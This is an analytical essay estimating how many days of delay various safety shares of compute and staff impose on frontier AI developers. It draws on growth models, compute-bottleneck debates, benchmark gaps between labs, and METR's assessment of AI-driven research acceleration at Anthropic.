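These delays are far longer than an ordinary safety share would cause. If compute would otherwise triple every year, then after one year a developer whose compute is frozen has a third of what it would have had, and after two years a ninth. To take that much from capability research, a safety team would need 67 percent of the developer's compute after one year and 89 percent after two. A constant safety share of 10 percent leaves capability research with 90 percent of the compute it would otherwise have, however long the share lasts.

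METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that the AI Futures model's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification. A simpler model can show that the result doesn't depend on complicated equations, but not that researchers guessed the value of compute correctly.

### Is compute a hard limit?

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that researchers could make much more progress with the chips they already have. He was writing about a future in which AI does the research and the number of researchers grows enormously, but his argument also bears on how well a developer could adapt to having slightly fewer chips.

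He was replying to people who use estimates of σ from the rest of the economy. One study of American manufacturing found a σ of about 0.7 between workers and equipment. If AI research had the same σ, and people and compute started out equally important, unlimited researchers could make progress only about six times faster with today's chips. At a σ of about 0.83, the limit would be 32 times today's speed.

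Davidson thinks these estimates make compute look more limiting than it is. They usually come from data where the ratio of workers to equipment varies about twofold, and they measure short-term effects. If a factory suddenly doubles its workforce, people get in one another's way, but given time it can reorganise the work. Estimates over longer periods tend to show that inputs can replace each other more easily.

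He also points out that the estimates describe adding workers, not making them more capable. AI researchers can run smaller experiments, design them better, stop unpromising ones early and make the software more efficient. A washing-machine factory has fewer such options. When algorithms become twice as efficient, researchers can also run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. For these reasons he expects σ to lie between about 0.83 and 1.

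One objection is that researchers need to run experiments close to the size of the largest models. Better algorithms don't let a company run more of these experiments if developers use the savings to train still more capable models. If each experiment takes 1 percent of the compute of a final training run, the number a company can run depends only on the ratio of its total compute to the compute used in the final run.

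Davidson answered that researchers may be able to learn what they need from experiments that are ever smaller relative to the final model. He also thought that the number of near-frontier experiments had fallen over the previous ten years, because training runs had grown faster than the total supply of compute. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he saw no sign that it had.

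The discussion that followed weakened his second answer. One reader noted that a company spending $100 million on a model instead of $1 million could still run 500 experiments at a thousandth of the model's size, for half the cost of the model. Individual companies may therefore have kept up their near-frontier experiments even if the world ran fewer.

Another reader supported Davidson by arguing that compute for experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while labour had grown by only three or four. If the two were strong complements, labour should have become a hard limit long ago. Davidson found this persuasive against the version of the strong-complements claim that counts raw compute. He conceded that it was weaker against the version that counts near-frontier experiments, because their number has changed much less and so has not outgrown labour in the same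 way.

The disagreement is about whether improvements found on small models also work on large ones, which Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, calls a key crux. There is evidence that some important ones do not. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few changes that help more at larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that pretraining algorithms improved by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the frontier. But Cunningham and colleagues add that developers may have found improvements that help more at scale because they were looking for them. A company that expects to have 10 times the chips next year has little reason to search for methods that work best on small models.

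This dispute probably matters little if safety gets 10 percent of experiment compute. A developer with a tenth fewer experiment chips can make each experiment a tenth smaller and still run the same number. Researchers should learn nearly as much from a run at nine tenths of the planned size, unless the effect they are looking for appears only just above that size. Even if near-frontier experiments are essential, the full 10 percent loss in the table applies only if the developer cannot shrink them. Giving a third of experiment compute to safety would be harder to absorb, because researchers would have to draw conclusions from much smaller runs or drop many experiments.

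Davidson's point about reorganisation also suggests that a planned cut in chips, like a planned cut in staff, slows research less than a sudden one. Developers with little compute have adapted in the past. *Keeping up with the GPTs* credits the Chinese company DeepSeek with two influential algorithms and argues that a shortage of chips pushes companies to be efficient. It also says that such companies take risks on unusual ideas, while developers with huge training runs may prefer proven methods because they lose so much more if a run fails. This is at most partly reassuring for a frontier developer, because a company that is behind can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip some of the experiments they had to run.

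### A model with compute alone

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* takes a much stronger view of compute. In its main model, experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is experiment compute. The equation leaves out labour, which implies that a developer could move any number of researchers to safety without slowing down. This can't be quite true, since somebody has to come up with the experiments. The paper justifies the assumption on the grounds that it is plausible if compute is the main bottleneck and that it keeps the mathematics simple. It also acknowledges that the assumption rules out a future in which AI researchers speed up progress without more chips.

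The paper tests part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. The relationship between compute and time horizon is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, as the model predicts, which supports the claim that more training compute produces a longer time horizon. This comparison doesn't test the assumption relevant to safety staffing, that researchers matter for improving algorithms.

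Adding labour, as an appendix does, makes little difference to the forecast. With labour included, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent instead of 50. The forecast concerns a slowdown in growth, which begins around 2028 if OpenAI's compute follows the company's own projections. AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

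The same model gives a much smaller effect if safety's share of compute stays constant. The paper estimates that 1 percent more training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45 percent. It also uses an estimate that 1 percent more experiment compute eventually makes algorithms about 0.95 percent more efficient, which lengthens the time horizon as much as 0.95 percent more training compute would. If a developer permanently moves a tenth of both kinds of compute to safety, its models' time horizon ends up about 9 percent shorter than it would have been on the same date. If it moves a third of both, the time horizon ends up about 30 percent shorter. In either case, the percentage gap stops growing once algorithms have adjusted to the lower level of experiment compute.

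## How much calendar time does a given safety share cost?

A time horizon that is 9 percent shorter is hard to compare with the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Converting a safety share into days requires an exponent that covers training as well as research. The number of days also depends on whether the developer's staff and compute are still growing.

### A tenfold cut in compute

The most useful estimate of that exponent comes from a 2026 calculation with a modified version of the AI Futures Model, though it covers a far larger cut in compute than a typical safety team would cause. The calculation compares two developers whose staff and compute have both stopped growing. One keeps all its R&D compute, while the other loses 90 percent of it, with the cut spread evenly over experiments, AI agents and final training. The second developer takes about six times as long to get from one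 level of capability to the next, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a cut of about this size. It would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, which leaves 5 percent for capabilities. If a developer now uses half its compute for capability research and 5 percent for safety, as Gan assumes, its compute for capability research would fall tenfold. Less than half of the compute taken from capability research would go to safety, and the rest would go to customers.

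The calculation measures capability by effective training compute, E, which is the amount of training compute that would produce an equally capable model with 2025 methods. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines also counted better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Capability grows according to

dE/dt = T × S

where T is the training compute the developer uses per year and S is the efficiency of its software. The rate of progress is the proportional growth of E, or T × S / E. Software improves at a rate of R / S^β, where R is research effort and β again represents how much harder progress gets as technology advances. In what follows, α is the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute.

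When compute falls by a factor of k, T falls by k, while S and E initially stay the same. Progress therefore at first slows by a factor of k. It then partly recovers, because software keeps improving while capability grows slowly, so S rises relative to E. The recovery ends when software and capability grow at the same rate.

Call the slowdown at that point N. Research effort has fallen by k^α, which slows the growth of software. The developer also needs better software than before to reach any given level of capability, because it has less compute to train with. Its rate of progress, T × S / E, is N times lower and its T is k times lower, so at the same E its S must be k/N times higher. Better software is harder to improve, which slows research by a further factor of (k/N)^β. Putting these together,

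N = k^α × (k/N)^β

and solving for N gives

N = k^((α + β)/(1 + β)).

The formula gives sensible results at the extremes. If ideas barely get harder to find, β is close to zero and N is close to k^α, so progress slows only as much as research effort falls. If ideas get harder to find extremely quickly, β is very large and N approaches k. Better software then can't make up for missing chips, and a tenfold cut slows progress tenfold.

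A sixfold slowdown from a tenfold cut implies an overall exponent of 0.78, since 10^0.78 is about 6. The interval of 3.5 to 8 implies exponents of 0.54 to 0.90. With the AI Futures Project's α of 0.4, an exponent of 0.78 requires a β of about 1.7. The overall exponent is nearly twice α because losing chips both slows research on algorithms and leaves less compute for training. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today.

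The result also depends on how the model treats past training. Several earlier models multiply all the training compute used so far by the efficiency of the latest algorithms, which works badly for a sudden cut in compute. If the cut applies to that total, capability immediately drops tenfold, as if the developer had lost its existing models. If the total stays the same, each new algorithm improves training runs that ended years ago, and the cut slows progress by only about half or less. The 2026 calculation avoids both problems by applying new algorithms only to new training. However, it treats training as one continuous run, while real developers sometimes have to start from scratch. Restarting takes longer with fewer chips, so the actual slowdown may be somewhat larger.

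### Delays for ordinary safety shares

The same formula gives the slowdown for smaller cuts. A safety share of s leaves capability work with 1 − s of its compute, so a year's worth of progress takes 1/(1 − s)^0.78 years. The table shows the extra days at this exponent and at two others. An exponent of 0.4 reflects only the loss of research effort, and an exponent of 1 means progress slows in proportion to the cut.

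| Safety share | Exponent 0.4 | Exponent 0.78 | Exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1 day | 3 days | 4 days |
| 5 percent | 8 days | 15 days | 19 days |
| 10 percent | 16 days | 31 days | 41 days |
| 20 percent | 34 days | 69 days | 91 days |
| One third | 64 days | 136 days | 183 days |

For a 10 percent share, the exponents from 0.54 to 0.90 give a range of about 21 to 36 days.

These figures are uncertain because they extrapolate from an estimate for a 90 percent cut to much smaller cuts. The formula assumes that the exponent is the same for every size of cut, which may not be true. Under Amdahl's law, if four ninths of the work is serial, a tenfold cut in resources makes a project take six times as long, which also matches the 2026 estimate. But a 10 percent cut then adds only 23 days to a year's work instead of the formula's 31, and a one-third cut adds 101 days instead of 136.

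The estimate also applies to a period when AI does most of the research. For a cut made two years before AI can fully automate coding, the model's median slowdown is closer to fivefold. That implies an exponent of 0.70 and a delay of about 28 days for a 10 percent safety share.

### When staff and compute keep growing

The table assumes that staff and compute have stopped growing, but at frontier developers they are growing fast, and this makes a large difference. Suppose that all of a developer's inputs triple every year and that it gives a constant 10 percent to safety. Its capability teams have nine tenths of what they would otherwise have had. Inputs grow enough in 35 days to make up the missing tenth, so on any date these teams have the staff and chips that they would have had 35 days earlier without a safety team. Capability gradually falls about 35 days behind and then stays there.

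In general, if inputs grow g-fold a year, the lag settles at

ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln(g) years.

Gan proves a version of this for compute and calls it the replay identity. In his scenario compute quadruples every year, so a developer that waits a year can follow its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. It then reaches every level of capability exactly 12 months late.

The elasticity doesn't appear in the formula because two effects cancel out. If progress responds only weakly to inputs, a safety share slows it less, but each month of input growth also recovers less progress. The eventual lag therefore depends much less on the disputed exponents than the figures in the first table do, although it still depends on how fast inputs grow.

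Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Leading developers can grow faster. Anthropic's spending on compute has been rising about fourfold a year.

| Safety share | Inputs grow 2.5-fold a year | Threefold | Fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 4 days | 3 days | 3 days |
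| 5 percent | 20 days | 17 days | 14 days |
| 10 percent | 42 days | 35 days | 28 days |
| 20 percent | 89 days | 74 days | 59 days |
| One third | 162 days | 135 days | 107 days |

These are total delays, no matter how many years the safety share lasts. If inputs stay constant and the exponent is 0.78, a 10 percent share would delay five years of progress by about 156 days. If inputs triple every year, the same share would delay that progress by at most about 35 days.

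In Gan's scenario, a developer that moves a tenth of its capability compute to safety finishes the 18-month period about 18 days late, and would eventually be 28 days late if the same growth continued. About nine tenths of those 18 days have built up by the halfway point in capability, which a full-speed developer reaches after 15 months. A constant safety share therefore adds little time near the end, when models are most capable. The AI Futures Project criticizes fixed compute shares in general for the same reason, and would prefer to slow down late, when the risks are greater and AI can do more useful safety research.

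A developer that has had a safety team for years has already experienced most of the delay the team causes, so keeping the team adds almost no more. If all of Anthropic's inputs grew as fast as its spending on compute, its 6 percent safety share would put it about 16 days behind where it would be without safety work. Raising the share to 10 percent would add about 11 days.

In practice, a developer's staff grows more slowly than its compute. The AI Futures Project has estimated how fast each grows and how much each adds to research effort. On those estimates, permanently moving a tenth of a developer's experiment compute to safety would leave its algorithms about 25 days behind, and moving a tenth of its staff would leave them about 17 days behind. Its models would lag by less, because part of their improvement comes from larger training runs.

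Growth may also slow. If the growth of all inputs fell from threefold to twofold a year, the lag from a 10 percent share would lengthen from 35 to 55 days. If growth stopped, the developer would again lose time every year, as in the first table.

### Temporary diversions and slower growth

A safety team might need extra compute for only one project. Suppose a developer in Gan's scenario moves a tenth of its capability compute to safety for 12 months and then moves it back. At the end of the year, it is about 14 days behind. By the end of the 18-month period, it is about nine or ten days behind, and the delay keeps shrinking because a fixed amount of missed research takes less time to do with more chips. If compute had stopped growing, the same diversion would leave it about 19 days behind permanently.

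Slower growth, by contrast, causes a delay that keeps increasing. If the growth rate of inputs halves, a developer takes two years to reach the level it would have reached in one. It is one year behind after two years and two years behind after four. This is why *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* predicts long delays. In its forecast, if OpenAI's compute grows as the company projects, AI that can complete month-long tasks 80 percent of the time arrives seven years later than it would on the existing trend.

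A rising safety share can also produce a growing delay. If inputs tripled each year and the share rose from 10 to 20 and then 30 percent in successive years, the eventual lag would rise from 35 to 74 and then 119 days. But the share can't keep rising for long, so its effect can't match that of a lasting slowdown in input growth.

Safety work might slow the growth of inputs if it leads to weaker models that bring in less money to buy chips. Gan's model leaves this out, since its compute grows at the same rate whatever the developer does. Even a small effect could matter, because a developer whose inputs grew 2.9-fold a year instead of threefold would fall about 12 days further behind every year. After three years, the delay would be as long as the one from a 10 percent safety share.

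### Which chips go to safety

The first table spreads the cut evenly across R&D, but a developer could take all the chips from one use. By the same derivation as the tenfold estimate, cutting only research compute (experiments and agents) slows progress by a factor of k^(α/(1 + β)), and cutting only final training compute slows it by a factor of k^(β/(1 + β)).

The table shows results with frozen inputs when final training uses a tenth of R&D compute, roughly OpenAI's share in 2024, and safety needs 5 percent. The ranges cover two pairs of values that fit the tenfold estimate, α = 0.4 with β = 1.7 and α = 0.67 with β = 0.5.

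| Where the chips come from | Extra time per year's worth of progress |
|---|---|
| Customers | none |
| Experiments and agents | 3 to 9 days |
| All R&D in proportion | 15 days |
| Final training | 95 to 200 days |

Final training is affected so much because safety would need half of the chips used for final training. The same number of chips is only about a twentieth of what experiments and agents use.

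This contrast is probably too strong. If a chip added so much more progress in final training than in experiments, developers could speed up by moving chips from experiments to final training, and they would presumably have done so already. At a developer that divides its compute well, the last chip in each use adds about the same amount of progress, so a small safety team would cause roughly the same delay wherever in R&D its chips came from. Much of what counts as experiment compute also trains models, including ones the developer never releases, and the formula doesn't count that training. But a developer that needs more than a few percent of its compute for safety still has good reason not to take it from final training runs.

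Taking chips from customers avoids the delay, but customers get less for their money. In Gan's model, raising safety's share of all compute from 5 to 14.8 percent by taking compute from customers cuts their share by 22 percent and the value of the services they receive during the takeoff period by 11.5 percent. Value falls less than compute because Gan assumes that customers give up their least valuable uses first.

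Safety may not be able to take much compute from customers. Gan reports that serving paying customers accounts for at most 27 to 38 percent of Anthropic's spending on compute. If safety took another 10 percent of the company's total compute from those customers, they would lose between a quarter and nearly two fifths of what they use now. Lost sales on that scale would make it harder to buy chips later, which could slow growth and bring the delay back.

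### From one developer to the frontier

Delaying one developer doesn't necessarily delay the frontier, which is the most capable AI that any developer has. If the leader falls 60 days behind its original schedule and an unaffected rival is 40 days behind that same schedule, the rival reaches the next level first and the frontier slips by 40 days. If the rival is 90 days behind, the frontier slips by 60 days. To a first approximation, the frontier slips by the leader's delay or the rival's original gap, whichever is smaller. If a developer that is well behind the leader slows down, the frontier doesn't slip.

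The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, gives a rough idea of these gaps. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, two points amount to about 52 days. But in software engineering, which matters a great deal for AI research, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164.

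The leading developers often change places. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by October OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was tied for first with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, Bogaart and colleagues reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top spot has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. According to Epoch AI, no model since GPT-4 has led for much more than three months. In some of these changes, a company overtook its own earlier model, so the seven-week median doesn't directly measure the gap between companies.

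Converting scores into days has become less reliable as progress has sped up. Claude Fable 5 scored 161 in June 2026, and Fable 5.2 scored 13 points more five months later, which is over twice the usual rate. At that rate, a two-point gain takes about 23 days, but changes to the index in between may account for part of the rise. The index covers mostly released models, and outsiders don't know how the companies' unreleased models compare.

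The gaps between countries are longer. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Models that anyone can download are often closer to the frontier. Epoch AI found that the best of them have trailed it by an average of four months since January 2026, although Mantell and Stewart report a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

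The table combines these gaps with the lags for inputs that triple each year.

| Who gives compute and staff to safety | Nearest unaffected rival | Frontier delay, 10 percent share | Frontier delay, one-third share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two tied leaders | level | none | none |
| A sole leader, two points ahead | 52 days behind | 35 days | 52 days |
| Every American developer | 7 months behind | 35 days | 135 days |

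A 10 percent share at a single leading company could therefore delay the frontier by between zero and about a month. For larger shares, it matters much more whether other developers do the same.

This calculation assumes that slowing the leader doesn't slow the rival, but rivals learn from the leader. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that American researchers discovered. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) builds a model to match this estimate. In the model, a country six months behind initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader. That help fades as the gap closes, so the country needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.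 If American companies delay themselves by more than their lead, the frontier may therefore slip by more than the length of that lead.

The gap can also overstate a rival's catch-up time. If Gan's follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months. Its compute keeps growing, so it makes the same progress faster than the leader did. This case is probably a better guide to competition between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which are closer in size.

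Competitors might also change their plans when one developer slows down. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three racing companies finish the takeoff period in 18 months, but would need 69 if they all followed the same limit on research. If only one adopts the slower pace, the others slow partway to that pace because they face less competition. This response depends on how the rewards for winning are set up, the paper cautions. The paper also notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, requires safety audits but doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. If the companies' inputs grew at similar rates, an agreement to give the same share of R&D to safety would delay each company by a similar amount, so none would fall far behind.

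## Does the cost change when AI systems do the research?

Most of the estimates so far treat people and chips as separate inputs, so a developer can move some of its people to safety and leave its chips where they are. The two inputs are no longer separate when AI agents do the research, because the agents run on chips. If a fully automated developer moves a tenth of its capability research chips to safety, its capability research loses a tenth of its experiments and a tenth of its researchers.

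In a discussion of export controls on AI chips, Greenblatt estimated that a fivefold cut in compute would make algorithmic progress about 2 times slower with the same human researchers as before, and about 3.5 times slower if AI did all the research. Dividing the logarithm of each slowdown by the logarithm of the cut gives exponents of ln 2 / ln 5 = 0.43 and ln 3.5 / ln 5 = 0.78. The table also applies these exponents to smaller cuts.

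| Who does the research | Exponent on compute | Fivefold cut | 10 percent cut | One-third cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 2 times slower | 4.4 percent slower | 16 percent slower |
| AI | 0.78 | 3.5 times slower | 7.9 percent slower | 27 percent slower |

Greenblatt started with a formula in which the speed of research is the square root of labour times the square root of compute. With human researchers, a fivefold cut in compute leaves labour unchanged and slows progress by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Survey figures from *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, give compute an exponent of 0.43 instead of 0.5, which reduces the slowdown to a factor of about 2.

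When AIs do the research, the cut also reduces the number of researchers to a fifth. Each one still thinks as fast and as well as before, and Greenblatt believes that having fewer researchers does less harm than having slower ones, so he takes a second square root for the parallelization penalty. The loss of labour then slows progress by a further factor of 5^0.25, or about 1.5, for a total slowdown of about 3.3 times. He rounded this up to 3.5 because he expects experiments to matter more once AI does the research, and because a shortage of chips might also make the AI researchers somewhat slower.

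These are one person's guesses about a large cut, and the exponents may not be the same for a small one. But the reason for the difference doesn't depend on the exact numbers. As long as extra AI researchers are of some use, taking away their chips also takes away research work that a developer with only human researchers would not lose.

Automating research adds less delay than the rise from 0.43 to 0.78 suggests, because a cut across all R&D compute also shrinks final training runs, and that loss is the same whoever does the research. With Greenblatt's exponents in the formula behind the tenfold-cut estimate, a 10 percent cut with no growth in inputs delays a year's worth of progress by 25 to 32 days with human researchers and by 34 to 37 days with AI researchers. Both ranges cover the same two values for how quickly ideas get harder to find. Automation therefore adds about five to ten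 days.

### How much has AI sped up research at Anthropic?

Anthropic is between Greenblatt's two cases, since Claude led about a quarter of its research in August. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how this has affected the pace of progress.

METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with researchers, although Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says the work took about two and a half full-time staff and fifteen interviews, and that METR took no payment.

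Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not have surprised them. They based this partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

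That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

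METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up by October 2026. It thought other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025, and one employee told it that hiring was probably the biggest factor. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project (2026), estimates from METR's figures that AI has made the pace 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues now expect that at some point in 2027 a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. If they are right, the lower row of the table could apply within about a year.

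METR's findings on bottlenecks would be the most useful for estimating how much assigning people and compute to safety slows progress, since they could show whether Anthropic's research was limited by chips, people or unfinished experiments. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the underlying analysis.

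Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the details could help its competitors go faster. The reason is plausible, but outsiders have to take METR's judgement largely on trust. Bot Mutiny adds that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. If so, the company's figure of 6 percent for safety's share still lacks outside confirmation.

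### What a doubling means for staff

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it has probably sped up research labour by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Models improve through better algorithms and larger training runs. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of progress, and Cotra allows for a factor of two to three. Algorithmic progress depends on labour and experiment compute. If both matter equally and experiment compute hasn't increased to match, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months labour may need to speed up closer to ten times.

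In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That is close to Cotra's figure, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People can finish their own tasks much faster and still spend most of the week waiting for training runs.

Cotra's tenfold speed-up means that each researcher fits ten days of thinking, coding and meetings into one day. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses the same idea, defining a fourfold speed-up as one where the company would be equally happy without AI if each technical employee could do four hours of work every hour. Matching a tenfold speed-up would take 100 times as many researchers under Greenblatt's square-root penalty, which is why Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring.

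If AI multiplies everyone's work by ten, moving a tenth of the capability staff to safety still removes a tenth of the labour, so in Cotra's simple model it slows progress by the same percentage as it would without AI. The slowdown would be smaller if the people who stay could direct their former colleagues' agents as well as their own. If AI eventually does all the research, the number of people will stop affecting its speed, so a safety team could hire from the capability teams without slowing them down.

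METR found that, as of October, AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described early signs of such contributions. The people who do this work may be harder to spare than before, because if they choose the wrong direction, many more AI agents now end up working on the wrong problem.

### Did AI or compute cause the speed-up?

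METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but training is only one use of R&D compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that much of the credit belongs to the chips that researchers use to test ideas. His model is

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

with exponents from earlier work by Greenblatt. Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. They now have K times as many ideas to test, so each additional chip is worth more to the company than before. If the company can get chips at a constant cost, its best response is to increase R&D compute by a factor of K as well. Progress then speeds up by K^0.55 × K^0.45, which is K, and compute deserves 45 percent of the credit.

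If this is applied to METR's 80 percent, AI accounts for 44 percent of the speed-up, R&D compute for 36 percent and other causes for 20 percent. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, gives this split. The table converts the percentages into multiples of the old pace. It treats them as shares of the logarithm of two, so the numbers in each column multiply to two.

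| Cause | METR | Tadepalli |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 1.74 times | 1.36 times |
| Growth in R&D compute | no separate figure | 1.28 times |
| Other causes | 1.15 times | 1.15 times |

Some of what METR's interviewees said fits Tadepalli's account. Brinsa reports that one researcher said coding a single idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never got run, and that with AI people try many more. According to Barlark, another described ideas and compute as the only remaining bottlenecks. If researchers are running many more experiments, they presumably have more chips, unless the experiments have become much smaller.

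The most questionable assumption is that each additional chip costs the same. A company that wants more R&D compute has to buy it in a tight market or take it from customers and final training runs, and both get harder as the amount grows. Tadepalli accepts that the assumption is probably wrong, but he calculates that the cost of an additional chip would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling of R&D compute for AI's share to reach 80 percent.

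He considers two other ways METR's figure could be right. The first is that Anthropic was slow to reassign its chips. But it would have to have made less than a third of the optimal adjustment after a full year, which he finds hard to believe of a company that constantly reviews how it uses its compute. The second is that labour's exponent is much larger than 0.55. But frontier developers spend more on R&D compute than on staff, which suggests a smaller exponent. With Ho and Whitfill's exponent of 0.67 for compute, AI's own share of the speed-up would fall to about 26 percent.

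Tadepalli's case is about what a sensible company would have done, and the figures for what Anthropic did are not public. His split also requires about 1.7 times as much R&D compute as Anthropic's earlier growth would have provided, if that compute is to speed up progress by 1.28 times at an exponent of 0.45. R&D already took about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025, so the company could barely have reached that level even by taking every chip away from customers, which it plainly didn't do.

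Anthropic would therefore have had to buy chips faster than before. Its spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You of Epoch AI. But compute was already growing fast during METR's baseline period, and only growth above that trend can explain an acceleration. Average growth since 2023 doesn't show whether R&D compute grew faster than the trend after October 2025. Tadepalli is probably right that compute explains part of the acceleration, but 36 percent looks high.

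Part of the disagreement may be about how to measure AI's contribution. Tadepalli suggests that METR could have credited AI with all its indirect effects, including the extra experiments that became worth running only because AI had made ideas easy to generate. Both sets of numbers could be right under that definition.

The two accounts differ less than they seem to on how much giving chips to a safety team slows progress. Under Tadepalli's exponents, moving a tenth of R&D compute to safety slows software progress by 4.6 percent if people supply the labour, so a developer that would have doubled its pace speeds up by a factor of 1.91 instead. If AI supplies all the labour and runs on the same chips, the slowdown is 7.4 percent with Greenblatt's parallelization penalty and 10 percent without it.

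METR gave no exponent for compute. But if AI really did nearly all of this without extra experiment compute, researchers must have become much better at learning from the experiments they could run on the chips they had, and losing a few experiments should slow them less than Tadepalli's model predicts. They would still need chips to run the agents.

Which account is right matters much more for a limit on R&D compute. If Anthropic had kept R&D compute on its old trend, it would have sped up by a factor of about 1.6 instead of 2 on Tadepalli's split, and by nearly the full factor of 2 if AI caused the speedup without help from extra chips. Tadepalli therefore thinks his argument favours regulations that restrict R&D compute. Giving safety a constant tenth doesn't stop R&D compute from growing, so most of the acceleration remains on either account.

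### When there are more AI researchers than a developer can use

Tadepalli's and Greenblatt's formulas both assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether there are a thousand of them or a billion. With enough researchers, there would then be no limit to how fast progress could be. The assumption of a constant speedup becomes doubtful when millions of AI systems do the research.

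Trammell thinks this is implausible, because research also depends on parallelization technology, the tools that let researchers divide up work and combine the results. Examples include a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a factory at once, and Anthropic's agent teams, a system for coordinating many AI agents on one project. At any moment, the available tools limit how many researchers a developer can use, and researchers beyond that limit add nothing.

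AI systems that do research should have a higher ceiling than human researchers. Copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-time jump when AI takes over from people. But copies have the same blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

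Progress after the jump depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the ceiling never matters and the usual formulas hold. If it improves more slowly than the supply grows but faster than technology in general, AI research still accelerates without limit, but later. If it improves more slowly than technology in general, automation may make progress permanently faster but not continually accelerating.

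Trammell doesn't discuss safety teams, but his model implies that once a developer has more AI researchers than it can use on capabilities, it can move the surplus to safety without slowing capability research. Suppose it has the chips to run 100,000 AI researchers but can use only 80,000 of them on capabilities. Moving up to 20 percent of the total to safety wouldn't slow capability research. Moving 30 percent would leave 70,000, so useful input to capability research would fall by 12.5 percent rather than 30 percent.

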